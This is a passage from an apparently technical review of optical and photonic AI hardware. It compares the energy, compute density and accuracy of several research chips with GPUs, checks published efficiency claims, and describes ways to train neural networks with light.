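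The result against the B200 is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and the review's writers include developers of both Lightening-Transformer and SimPhony. The test also used a small weight matrix of 524,288 entries, or about half a megabyte at 8 bits, which fits easily in a chip's own memory. Conversion and modulation used more energy than data movement in this test, which would be unlikely if the weights came from HBM. At 105 picojoules per byte and four uses per weight, reading them would add 26 picojoules to every MAC.

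### Ways to convert less

Letting charge build up in the detector over more pulses before each reading reduces the number of conversions. In the model by Morison and colleagues, adding up four times as many products per reading halves the ADC's power. The ADC takes a quarter as many readings, but each one uses twice the energy because a longer sum covers a wider range and needs more levels.

Another approach represents numbers with on-off pulses instead of levels of brightness. Bhatta and Thakkar simulated microring designs in which each 8-bit number is a stream of 256 pulses, and its value is the share of pulses that are on. Optical gates multiply two streams by letting a pulse through only when both are on. If one stream is on half the time and an independent one is on 40% of the time, the output is on 20% of the time.

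These designs need no DACs and used about 91% less energy in operation than the analog versions, but needed 4.3 to 4.6 times as much chip area. At 30 billion pulses per second, each stream carries only about 117 million numbers per second, so the machine needs many more streams in parallel. One version would take up 7,703 square millimeters.

A network can also have fewer weights to set. Zhu and colleagues describe a chip that makes blocks of its weight matrix follow a repeating pattern, which cuts the number of trainable weights by up to 75% with little loss of accuracy. But the model has to be designed for the hardware from the start, so this doesn't help an operator who wants to run an existing language model.

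### Reading a 70-billion-weight model

A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. At the speed of the A100 in the earlier example, reading all the weights for one user's next token takes 35 milliseconds. Memory therefore limits the model to about 29 tokens per second, even if the multiplications take no time.

Reading 70 billion bytes at 105 picojoules each takes about 7.3 joules, while 70 billion MACs at the A100's 1.4 picojoules each take about 0.1 joules. Batching spreads the memory energy over more tokens:

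| Users in the batch | Memory energy per token | Arithmetic energy per token | Most that free arithmetic could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 joules | 0.1 joules | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.73 joules | 0.1 joules | 12% |
| 100 | 0.073 joules | 0.1 joules | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 joules | 0.1 joules | 93% |

Memory and arithmetic use equal energy at about 75 users. The bottom row also applies to prefill for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Optical processors could therefore save the most energy on long prompts and in busy data centers, and almost none on a device that serves one person.

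Long conversations make batching less effective, because the processor must also read each user's own keys and values for every new token. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer. After 10,000 tokens, a conversation's keys and values fill 1.6 gigabytes, and reading them takes 0.17 joules per new token. With 100 such users, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save at most about 30% of the total, instead of 57%. Even with 1,000 users, it would save less than 40%, and their keys and values would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory.

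A batch large enough for a GPU may be far too small for an optical core whose weights are slow to change. At 5 billion vectors per second, a batch of 100 passes through the core in 20 nanoseconds. If heaters then take 10 microseconds to set the next weights, the core computes only 0.2% of the time, while the laser and heaters keep drawing power. The core would need a batch of 50,000 vectors to compute half the time. Fast modulators avoid the wait, but then every weight needs a fast conversion.

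Some comparisons with GPUs leave out the memory that holds the weights. Bhatta and Thakkar estimate that, when handling one request at a time, photonic designs would reduce the product of energy and time about a hundredfold compared with Nvidia's H100. Their simulator includes on-chip memory but no HBM, while their estimate for the H100 accounts for its memory bandwidth. Reading the weights takes most of the energy and time in this setting, so the real advantage would probably be much smaller. Bhatta and Thakkar also expect that memory and weight changes may narrow the gains as models grow.

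### How much computing fits on a chip

Compute density, in TOPS per square millimeter, affects both the cost of a chip and the number of chips a data center needs. Optical parts are large, but the electronics around them often take up more room. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give these areas for one channel at 10 billion samples per second:

| Part | Area in square millimeters |
|---|---|
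| ADC | 0.18 |
| Laser | 0.10 |
| Amplifier | 0.08 |
| DAC | 0.05 |
| Modulator | 0.04 |
| Photodetector | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.46 |

A weight in an interferometer mesh takes up only 0.002 square millimeters, but the number of weights grows as N² while the number of channels grows as N. At 10 billion vectors per second, this gives:

| Mesh | Area of channels | Area of weights | Speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
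| 8 by 8 | 3.7 mm² | 0.1 mm² | 1.3 TOPS | 0.3 TOPS/mm² |
| 64 by 64 | 29 mm² | 8 mm² | 82 TOPS | 2.2 TOPS/mm² |
| 256 by 256 | 118 mm² | 131 mm² | 1,311 TOPS | 5.3 TOPS/mm² |

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 TOPS for 8-bit numbers on a die of 814 square millimeters, or 2.4 TOPS per square millimeter. A 64 by 64 mesh nearly matches that density on paper, but its 4,096 heaters would draw about 100 watts for 82 TOPS. The 256 by 256 mesh has an even higher density on paper, but at the splitter losses given earlier, only about a millionth of the light would get through its longest path.

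The study's upper limits on compute density are 10 TOPS per square millimeter for meshes, 2 for crossbars and 0.5 for ring banks, compared with 1.55 for IBM's Hermes. Ring banks are the most efficient but have the lowest density, because their limited range of wavelengths keeps large banks slow.

None of these figures include much memory, which also takes up space. Putra and colleagues simulated the two standard versions of Lightening-Transformer at 4 bits. The smaller version takes up about 60 square millimeters and uses about 15 watts, and the larger takes up about 112 square millimeters and uses about 28 watts. Memory, DACs and the optical cores take up most of the area, while modulators, DACs, photodetectors and ADCs use most of the power.

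### Checking a claim of 36.5 picojoules per operation

In *Photonic Convolutional Neural Network with Pre-Trained In-Situ Training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) describe a photonic chip that recognizes handwritten digits but exists only in simulation. They calculate that it would use 36.5 picojoules per operation and be 220 to 330 times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs.

At its rated peak, a B200 uses 0.89 picojoules per 16-bit MAC, so 36.5 picojoules would be about 41 times as much. Ranjan and colleagues call their operations MACs, but the formula in an earlier version of their paper counts two operations per MAC. If the new version does the same, their chip uses 73 picojoules per MAC, about 82 times as much as the B200.

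The figure comes from this calculation:

1. The chip draws 10.83 watts. Its 1,562 heaters account for 7.81 watts of this and its modulators for 3.
2. It takes 843 nanoseconds to process one image, so each image takes 9.1 microjoules.
3. Dividing by 249,480 operations gives about 36.5 picojoules.

The 10.83-watt figure leaves out the ADCs, most of the DACs' power, the detector amplifiers, a digital buffer and the laser. The paper estimates that the whole system would draw about 14.3 watts, which raises the energy per operation to 48 picojoules.

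The GPU figures behind the claim appear in the earlier version of the paper. They assume that each GPU processes a single small image at a time:

| GPU | Power | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia T4 | 40 watts | 50 microseconds | 2,000 microjoules |
| Nvidia H100 | 200 watts | 10 microseconds | 2,000 microjoules |
| Nvidia A100 | 150 watts | 20 microseconds | 3,000 microjoules |

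Dividing 2,000 and 3,000 by 9.1 gives 220 and 330, the two ends of the claimed range. But 3,000 microjoules for 249,480 operations is about 12,000 picojoules per operation, roughly 17,000 times what the A100's matrix units need. A network this small leaves nearly all of a GPU idle. Processing thousands of images together would spread that energy over all of them.

The B200's figure is based on its rated peak, which few real jobs reach. Even so, the GPU would have to waste more than 97% of its energy to match the photonic chip's 36.5 picojoules per MAC. Replacing the heaters with tiny mechanical switches would cut the photonic chip's energy use to about 10 picojoules per MAC by the paper's estimate, still at least 11 times the B200's figure. The claimed advantage applies only when small images arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. For that job, the natural competitor is a small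 digital chip that draws a few watts or less, and the paper's table doesn't include one.

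## What have working machines achieved?

Since 2023, several groups have built optical processors complete with converters and control circuits and run real tasks on them. The best of these machines run ordinary neural networks with little loss of accuracy. However, all of the machines are small. Lightmatter's processor, the most capable with a documented power figure, uses several times as much energy per operation as a current GPU.

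### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter described its processor in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, published in Nature in April 2025. One package holds six chips: four photonic tensor cores, each with a 128 by 128 matrix, and the electronic chips that control them. Lightmatter says the package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) point out that light carries the inputs but electronics add up the products.

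The processor's rated speed is 65.5 trillion operations per second. It uses a 16-bit version of adaptive block floating point, the format in which a group of numbers shares one scale. In each cycle, the four cores carry out 4 × 128² = 65,536 MACs, or 131,072 operations, which gives the clock rate:

65.5 trillion ÷ 131,072 = 500 million cycles per second

The machine therefore reaches its rated speed only when every element of every core is busy. Its clock is also slow compared with many proposed optical designs, which assume 5 or 10 billion vectors per second.

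The processor's main achievement is running standard networks without modification. Programmers use PyTorch or TensorFlow, the usual software for neural networks, and don't have to retrain a model for the chip. Lightmatter ran ResNet, BERT and a reinforcement learning program that plays Atari games on it. According to a Nature Asia press summary, the processor also wrote text in the style of Shakespeare, classified film reviews and played Pac-Man.

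In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report that a version of ResNet run optically reached 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten categories. If the digital network classified 95 of 100 pictures correctly, the optical one would get about 93 right. That is a good result for an analog machine, and Liu and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate it, because they work for Lightmatter's competitor Lightelligence. They add that training a network to expect low precision can reduce the loss of accuracy on harder tasks.

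The optical chips are very large for the work they do. According to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025), each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimeters, so the four cover about 1,400 square millimeters. That gives 0.047 TOPS per square millimeter, about one fiftieth of the density of Nvidia's H100. Lightmatter's team expects to fit on one chip a 512 by 512 core, which would have 16 times as many elements as a present core. If its area grew in proportion, it would cover about 5,600 square millimeters, nearly seven times the area of an H100, so the parts would have to be much smaller.

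### Operations per watt, compared with a GPU

Lightmatter's processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and uses 1.6 watts of light. Its peak efficiency is therefore:

65.5 TOPS ÷ (78 + 1.6) watts = 0.82 TOPS/W

This equals 2.4 picojoules per MAC. The table compares it with electronic chips at their own rated peaks:

| Processor | Number format | TOPS/W | Picojoules per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 16-bit block floating point | 0.82 | 2.4 |
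| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Nvidia H200 | 8-bit | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Most efficient recent GPUs | 8-bit | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| IBM's analog electronic chip | Analog | 1.74 to 9.34 | 0.21 to 1.15 |

Meyer and colleagues list the H200 at 5.65 TOPS/W, twice the figure in the table, because they use Nvidia's rating for networks in which half the weights are zero and can be skipped. The table's figure is a fairer comparison with Lightmatter's rating, which counts every multiplication. The 4.5 TOPS/W for recent GPUs, from *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), also counts every multiplication.

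Lightmatter's processor uses 2.7 times as much energy per operation as a GPU working with 16-bit numbers, and 5.5 times as much as the best GPUs working with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit comparison is probably more accurate, because an analog core can't deliver 16 bits of precision, whatever the format of its inputs and outputs.

The power figures also cover different things. Nvidia's 700 watts for the H200 includes its high-bandwidth memory, whereas Lightmatter's six chips are all tensor cores or control electronics. The host computer, which has two ordinary Intel processors for up to eight optical ones, needs power too. It is unclear whether the 78 watts include the laser's electricity. If not, a 20%-efficient laser would need another 8 watts, lowering the efficiency to 0.76 TOPS/W.

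Lightmatter nevertheless claims "accuracy and efficiency comparable to existing electronic systems." The accuracy results support the accuracy claim, but the efficiency is only loosely comparable. However, the processor's control chips use a 12-nanometer manufacturing process, several generations behind Nvidia's. Newer electronics would reduce the power used by the converters and control circuits, but not the light that the optics need.

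### PACE and the value of a short delay

Lightelligence presented its Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine, or PACE, in the same issue of Nature. PACE is a 64 by 64 matrix engine with more than 16,000 photonic components, bonded to a control chip made with a 28-nanometer process. It is an incoherent design, and Lightelligence built it to return an answer as quickly as possible, even on a single small problem.

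The task is the Ising problem, in which a set of two-way switches influence one another and the goal is to find the best combination of settings. Many practical problems have the same form. One is max-cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. PACE searches for a solution in a loop:

1. Each of 64 inputs enters as light or dark, for 1 or 0.
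2. The 64 by 64 array of modulators applies the weights, which describe how the switches influence one another.
3. Electronics compare each of the 64 sums with a programmable 8-bit threshold and produce a new 1 or 0.
4. The new values enter the optics, and the loop repeats until they stop changing.

Noise can help here, because a search that always moves toward a better answer may get stuck at a mediocre one, and a random disturbance can push it out. Lightelligence's engineers adjust the noise through the laser power and the detector amplifiers. The multiplication itself is precise for an analog machine, averaging 7.61 bits. To achieve this, the engineers measure the result that each setting of each digital-to-analog converter produces, store the results in a table, and keep the chip at a steady temperature.

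Liu and colleagues report a delay of 3 nanoseconds per pass through the loop. Lightelligence's product page *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, for a version with about 12,000 photonic devices, gives the optical delay as 150 picoseconds, or 5% of 3 nanoseconds. Memory, converters, amplifiers and threshold circuits probably take most of the rest. The delay limits the speed of the search because each pass needs the result of the previous one. PACE's clock runs at 1 billion cycles per second, which would allow 8.2 TOPS with a stream of independent vectors, but at one pass every 3 nanoseconds the loop performs about 2.7 TOPS.

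Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. Each cycle takes 3 nanoseconds, so 5 nanoseconds is too short for two cycles, and the figure probably describes one step of the search rather than a whole solution. The ratio is plausible either way, since Liu and colleagues also put the advantage at two orders of magnitude. But it implies a GPU time of 2.5 microseconds, and a GPU can take that long just to start a small job. A digital chip made for the same task would be a closer competitor, and it would need adders but no multipliers because the inputs are only 0 or 1.

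PACE therefore shows that a fairly large optical core can work reliably inside a fast electronic loop. It provides little evidence about whether such a core could run language models, which usually need many more than 64 inputs per layer and activations with more than two possible values.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Kalinin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a machine that relies even less on converters. It keeps the signal analog through many passes and converts it to bits only at the end. Sixteen tiny LEDs produce the inputs, and two panels of adjustable pixels hold a 16 by 16 matrix of weights, one panel for the positive weights and one for the negative. Sixteen detectors add up the products. Analog circuits then apply a nonlinear function and drive the LEDs again. One pass takes about 20 nanoseconds.

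The machine runs equilibrium models, networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values settle. For example, suppose each pass halves a value and adds 1. Starting from 0, the value goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and settles at 2. If noise pushes it to 2.2, the next two passes bring it back towards 2, to 2.1 and then 2.05. An ordinary network doesn't correct errors this way, so an error in one layer passes on to the next.

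The team tested the machine on several jobs:

- **Image classification.** The machine classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It gave the same label as a detailed computer model of itself for 99.8% of the images, and was slightly more accurate than simple digital networks with the same number of weights.
- **Curve fitting.** It reproduced a bell curve and a wave, but noise made it necessary to average up to 11 runs.
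- **Medical imaging.** It reconstructed one line of a 32 by 32 test image after the team had removed 37.5% of the measurements. The team also reconstructed a real brain scan with more than 200,000 variables, but only on the computer model.
- **Settling financial trades.** Given 46 transactions among 37 parties, it found the way to complete as many as possible.

The optics did only a small part of the image classification. Each image has 784 pixels, and a digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduced them to 16 numbers. The optical layer has 256 weights, about 2% of the total. It ran about nine times per image and still did only about 15% of the multiplications. A larger version had 4,096 optical weights, but split them among 16 separate networks that took turns on the same hardware. Nine passes take 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled the output for 6.4 microseconds to make sure it was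 stable.

Microsoft's headline efficiency of 500 TOPS/W, more than 100 times that of the best GPUs, is a projection for a much larger machine. It would have 100 million weights in 25 modules, run at 2 billion passes per second and draw 800 watts:

2 × 100 million × 2 billion = 400,000 TOPS

400,000 TOPS ÷ 800 watts = 500 TOPS/W

The existing machine has 256 weights and makes 50 million passes per second, which comes to 0.026 TOPS. The projection assumes about 390,000 times as many weights and 40 times the speed. The LEDs would also have to switch much faster than the present ones, which have a bandwidth of 200 megahertz. Kalinin and colleagues point out that factories already make all the necessary parts in volume, but acknowledge that shrinking the optics to modules of about 4 centimeters is a challenge.

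The projected advantage over a GPU also depends on whether people want equilibrium models. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a digital computer takes about nine times as long to run an equilibrium model as an ordinary network of the same size. If an ordinary network could do the same job in a single pass, the advantage would fall from about 110 times to about 12.

### A nine-input processor in a rack

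Meyer and colleagues, based mainly at Heidelberg University, built a much smaller machine that is easier to compare with an ordinary accelerator. Their chip is a crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs, and it adds the products as light. The Belgian research center imec made it using a standard production process for optical chips. The chip sits in a 19-inch rack with its converters and amplifiers, and programmers control it through PyTorch. A single laser source supplies evenly spaced wavelengths, one per input.

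The converters run at 4 billion samples per second, but each input takes four samples, so the chip handles 1 billion vectors per second. A single reading is off by 19.4% on average. Averaging four readings reduces the error to 10.9%, and averaging more brings it to about 3%, where imperfect weight settings become the main source of error. The error stayed nearly constant over two hours, which is encouraging because temperature drift affects many optical chips.

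The team trained two networks digitally, adding artificial noise toward the end so that the networks would tolerate errors like the chip's. On handwritten digits, the optical version of the first network reached 91% accuracy with one reading per result. With four readings, which took longer, it reached 98.1%, close to the digital version. On CIFAR-10, the optical version of the second network classified 72% of 400 pictures correctly. The chip performed 97.5% of the operations in the first network and 99% in the second, far more than the optical share in Microsoft's image classification.

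The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 8,192 inputs, which the chip's small core has to process in 911 groups of nine. When electronics add up the results, random errors partly cancel, but errors that are always in the same direction accumulate. Running only this layer digitally raised the accuracy by 6%.

Changing the weights is very slow, at 62 milliseconds per load, mainly because of the control electronics. The CIFAR-10 network has enough weights to fill the 9 by 3 crossbar about 8,500 times, so loading them all once would take nearly nine minutes. Many images can share each load, but even a single image would have to wait for every load.

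Meyer and colleagues project a total power of 2.5 watts, nearly all of it for the electronics around the optical core. This gives 0.022 TOPS/W, or 93 picojoules per MAC. The four-reading mode, which produced the best accuracy, does a quarter of the useful work for the same power, so each MAC takes about 370 picojoules. A core this small spreads the energy used for conversion over few multiplications. The team calculates that a 32 by 32 core with four sets of wavelengths would reach 8.2 TOPS at the same clock rate.

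*LightIN* describes another small chip with much better stated figures, at 1.875 picojoules per MAC and 6.22 bits of precision. It still uses about twice as much energy per MAC as a B200. The chip has 40 programmable cells and can also switch network signals and encrypt data. It multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with light traveling in both directions. To reach its stated 1.92 TOPS with so few weights, it would have to process 30 billion vectors per second in each direction.

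### The University of Sydney's fixed chip

The smallest device is also the least flexible, because its weights can't be changed after manufacture. In *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing*, Sved, Song and colleagues (2025) used a computer to design a patch of silicon and glass whose irregular pattern scatters light toward the correct output. Each output stands for one category, and the brightest one is the answer. The patch for medical images has 15 inputs and six outputs and measures 30 by 20 micrometers, smaller than the cross-section of many human hairs.

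The University of Sydney's *Sydney researchers build ultra-compact AI chip operating at speed of light* (2026), a press release, states that the team trained the chip to classify more than 10,000 medical images, and that it reached 90 to 99% accuracy in simulations and experiments. Sved and colleagues separate the two kinds of result:

| Task | Simulated accuracy | Measured accuracy | Images measured |
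|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8% | 89% | 100 |
| Medical images | 99.1% | 90% | 60 |

The upper end of the press release's range therefore comes from simulation. With only 60 images, chance could account for several percentage points, so the chip's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. Sved and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to uneven connections between the chip and its optical fibers, which better alignment could improve.

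A digital network also compresses each medical image to 15 numbers before any light enters the chip. This network was trained partly on the correct labels, so it may already do much of the classification. The optical patch then performs the equivalent of a 15 by 6 matrix multiplication, which takes 90 MACs. Light crosses the patch in about a trillionth of a second, but the heaters that set the inputs are millions of times slower.

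The patch holds its weights without power, but the splitters, heaters, laser and light meter around it need power. Its tiny size is progress for fixed optical parts, such as those in a sensor that always does the same job, but an AI accelerator would need to load new weights.

### What ACCEL and Taichi compared with a GPU

Two earlier chips from Tsinghua University in Beijing produced the most quoted ratios in the field. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023) reported that the ACCEL chip reached 4,550 TOPS at 74,800 TOPS/W. In ACCEL, light from an image passes through patterned glass plates onto 1,024 photodiodes, and an analog circuit adds or subtracts their currents according to weights of +1 or −1. The circuit can load new weights, but the glass patterns are fixed.

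In the main test, ACCEL sorted pictures into horses, ambulances and wardrobes. It was 82.0% accurate, compared with 85.3% for LeNet-5, a small digital network from the 1990s. Each picture took 72 nanoseconds and 4.4 nanojoules, including the laser, memory and control circuits. On an Nvidia A100, a digital network of the same accuracy took 0.26 milliseconds and 18.5 millijoules. ACCEL was about 3,600 times as fast and used about one four-millionth of the energy.

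However, the A100 processed the pictures one at a time, which left it almost idle. Chen and colleagues calculate that LeNet needs 21.7 million operations to match ACCEL's accuracy. At 0.70 picojoules per operation, the A100 would need about 15 microjoules, roughly 1/1,200 of the energy it used. Even at that efficiency, it would use about 3,500 times as much energy as ACCEL. But this comparison covers only sorting pictures into three classes, and ACCEL's main weights are etched in glass.

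The figure of 74,800 TOPS/W also depends on how operations are counted. Chen and colleagues count 328 million per picture, the number it would take to multiply by a matrix linking the 160,000 points of a glass plate to the 1,024 photodiodes. When they count only the operations LeNet needs to reach the same accuracy, the efficiency falls by a factor of 15, to 4,950 TOPS/W. The second measure is more useful because it is based on the accuracy the machine achieves.

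ACCEL works best where the data already arrives as light, so it could be useful in cameras in cars or factories. In one test, with the scene lit by a phone's flashlight, it correctly identified the direction of moving vehicles in 85 of 100 cases. A data center would first have to convert its inputs from bits into an image.

Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) describes a chip with up to 64 inputs and outputs that combines fixed diffractive parts with adjustable interferometers. Taichi splits a hard task into many easier ones and spreads them across chips. For example, 11 yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 1,623 categories apart. Taichi reached 91.89% accuracy on 1,623 handwritten characters and 87.74% on photographs in 100 categories. Both tests are much harder than telling ten digits apart. Taichi also generated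 music, as well as pictures in the styles of painters.

Tsinghua claims that Taichi is 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than current AI chips. Taichi's figure is 160 TOPS/W, so the chips it was compared with must have achieved only 0.16 to 1.6 TOPS/W. Recent GPUs achieve 4.5 TOPS/W, which would make Taichi about 36 times as efficient. Tsinghua also describes the 160 TOPS/W as "on-chip" efficiency, which probably leaves out some of the equipment around the chip, whereas a GPU's rating covers the whole module. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" in the paper's title is an exaggeration for a chip that classifies images and generates art.

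### Large language models

The first claim that a large language model had run on optical hardware came in April 2026. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced that the company's Iris Nova server had run versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. The larger version has about 2,700 times as many weights as the language model Ning and colleagues ran on DUET. If the optics did most of the multiplication, it would be by far the largest model any optical machine has run.

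The announcement is hard to assess without knowing the speed in tokens per second, the accuracy compared with a digital run, and the share of the work done by light. Digital chips already run 70-billion-weight models in real time, so a server could do so even if its optical part contributed little.

Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) reports Lumai's claim that the system uses up to 90% less energy than conventional ones. Unless Lumai has also found a way to read the weights from memory using less energy, the A100 figures in the previous section imply that a 90% saving would require very large batches or long prompts. The design Lumai's researchers have published is aimed at such workloads.

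Other companies have shown smaller generative models. At a 2026 conference in Hamburg, the German company Q.ANT demonstrated two networks on its second-generation processor, according to PIC Magazine's *QANT demonstrates AI on photonic hardware*. One was a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, and the other predicts time series.

A standard benchmark would make these claims easier to compare. The best known is MLPerf, which sets the models, the accuracy they must reach and the rules for measuring speed and power. The published results for Lightmatter's processor, PACE, Microsoft's machine and the university chips all come from tests their builders chose. An MLPerf result for an optical server running Llama would let readers compare it directly with a GPU.

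### Useful accuracy at a small scale

The research machines with new results since 2025 differ widely in how much they can do and how well their builders have documented their energy use:

| Machine | Matrix size | Precision | Result | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 by 128 | 16-bit block format around an analog core | 97.8% of digital accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 0.82 TOPS/W at peak |
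| PACE | 64 by 64 | 7.61 bits, with binary inputs | Ising problems hundreds of times faster than a GPU | – |
| Microsoft | 16 by 16 | 9-bit weights | Same labels as its computer model for 99.8% of images | 500 TOPS/W, projected for 100 million weights |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 by 3 | 10.9% error with four readings | 98.1% on digits, 72% on CIFAR-10 | 0.022 TOPS/W, projected |
| University of Sydney | 15 by 6, fixed | About 3% error in the inputs | 90% on 60 medical images, 99.1% in simulation | – |

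Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle for networks of moderate size. Lightmatter's result is the strongest evidence for this, because the company ran standard models without adapting them to the hardware. Noise is a bigger problem for the smaller machines, but averaging and noise-aware training compensate for much of it on easy tasks.

The strongest measured advantage of light is a short delay on small problems, as in PACE and ACCEL. No machine in the table was measured to be more efficient than a GPU, and the highest efficiency figure is for a machine that nobody has built. Lightmatter's figure is the most informative because it covers a large, programmable processor, including its electronics, and it is several times worse than a GPU's.

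Size is the other large gap. Lightmatter's processor holds 65,536 weights at once across its four cores, more than any other machine in the table. To run a language model with 8 billion weights, it would have to refill those cores about 122,000 times for every token or batch of tokens it generates.

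## Can neural networks be trained with light?

Nearly all optical machines run networks already trained on a digital computer. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of carrying out backpropagation, the standard training method, in physical hardware. Researchers have still trained very small networks on optical chips, and they have used a GPU assisted by optical hardware to train a language model with about a billion weights.

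### What training adds to inference

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error. The example layer in the first section had weights 2, −1 and 0.5 for one output and 1, 3 and −2 for the other. It turned the inputs 4, 1 and 2 into 8 and 3. Suppose the right answers were 7 and 5, so the errors are 1 and −2. Training then takes four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The machine calculates the outputs and stores the inputs 4, 1 and 2 for later.
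2. **Backward pass.** It multiplies the errors by the transposed matrix, in which rows and columns swap places. For the first input this gives (2 × 1) + (1 × −2) = 0, and for the others −7 and 4.5. These become the errors of the layer before.
3. **Gradient.** It multiplies each error by each stored input. The weight between the first input and the first output gets 1 × 4 = 4.
4. **Update.** It subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from each weight. With a fraction of 0.01, the weight of 2 becomes 1.96.

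If the earlier layer ends in a nonlinear function, the machine must also multiply each returning error by that function's slope. An optical circuit that applies the function doesn't automatically supply its slope.

The first three steps take N² MACs each, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per example as inference. The machine also has to store each layer's inputs until the errors propagate back to that layer, and update the weights after every batch of examples, usually with more precision than inference needs.

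### Sending the error backward through a mesh

An interferometer mesh can do the backward pass without loading new weights. Light that enters from the output side comes out multiplied by the transposed matrix. Hughes, Minkov and colleagues (2018), in *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation*, showed that light could also measure the gradient for every phase shifter at once:

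1. Send the layer's input forward and measure the light's power at each phase shifter.
2. Send the error backward, measure the powers again and record the light that comes out.
3. Calculate the light that would retrace the error's path in reverse, add it to the original input, and send the sum forward. Measure the powers a third time.
4. Subtract the first two readings from the third.

If the input light has field a at some phase shifter and the reversed error light has field b, the subtraction gives:

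(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

This product is proportional to the gradient. If the fields are 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, the three powers are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.25, and subtracting the first two from the third leaves 0.12, which is twice the product. The method takes three runs per training example regardless of how many phase shifters the mesh has, while testing them one at a time takes at least one run for each. Hughes and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and their derivation assumes that the mesh loses no light.

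A Stanford team then tried it on a chip, as Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*. The chip multiplied by a 4 by 4 matrix and served as three layers in turn, while a computer applied the nonlinear functions. Small taps next to each phase shifter let 3% of the light escape, and a camera above the chip measured that light.

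The network learned to sort points on a plane, using 200 points for training and 50 for testing. It reached 96% test accuracy when the boundary was a circle. When the points formed two crescents, it reached 94% test accuracy but only 87% training accuracy, because errors in measuring the light's phase distorted the gradient. When the team substituted the correct phases, training accuracy rose to 95%. The team got these scores by running the learned settings on an ideal computer model of the chip. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review, also lists 97.2% on handwritten digits for this work, but that network was only simulated.

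Training took up to 31 hours, mostly because a motorized stage had to move the camera 15 times per update. Built-in detectors would remove that delay but add a great deal of hardware. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) points out that the method requires monitoring the light throughout the network at every step of training. A 64 by 64 mesh has about 4,096 phase shifters. Three readings at each come to about 12,300 per example, compared with 64 output readings in inference. Digitizing them all would cancel the energy savings of optics. Pai and colleagues therefore propose a small analog circuit at each phase shifter that measures the gradient and adjusts the setting directly. In their tests, this kind of measurement became less accurate as the mesh got closer to the right settings.

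*Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes a Nokia Bell Labs chip that also computes the nonlinear functions and their slopes. It has two inputs, eight hidden neurons, one output and 24 weights. Its nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, so the slope is either 0 or 1. The chip produces the slope by raising an amplifier's gain until the curve becomes a sharp step. A microcontroller still stores the data, applies the last nonlinear function and calculates the overall error.

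After training on 50 points, the chip sorted 200 points into two classes with up to 92.5% accuracy. More importantly, across five runs with different starting weights, training on the chip gave accuracy about as high and steady as running the network entirely on a computer. Accuracy varied widely when the team trained the network on a computer and then loaded the weights onto the chip. Supposedly identical parts of the chip differed by as much as 0.27 on a weight scale from −1 to 1, and on-chip training corrected for these differences without anyone measuring them.

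### Running forward on the chip and backward on a computer

Physics-aware training gets a similar benefit with much simpler optics. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) run each example through the real device and calculate the error from its output. They then use a digital model of the device for the backward pass.

For example, suppose a model predicts that a device multiplies its input by a setting w, but the device multiplies it by 1.1w. The input is 3 and the target is 6. Training on the model alone stops at w = 2, where the model gives 6 but the device gives 6.6. Physics-aware training uses the device's measured output, so it corrects the extra 0.6 by lowering w to about 1.82, where the device gives 6. The model only has to predict roughly how the output changes with w.

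Wright and colleagues demonstrated the method on optical, mechanical and electrical systems. But a digital computer still runs the backward pass and computes the gradient, which together make up about two thirds of the arithmetic in training. Even a perfect optical device could therefore reduce the digital arithmetic by only about a third.

### Training with forward passes only

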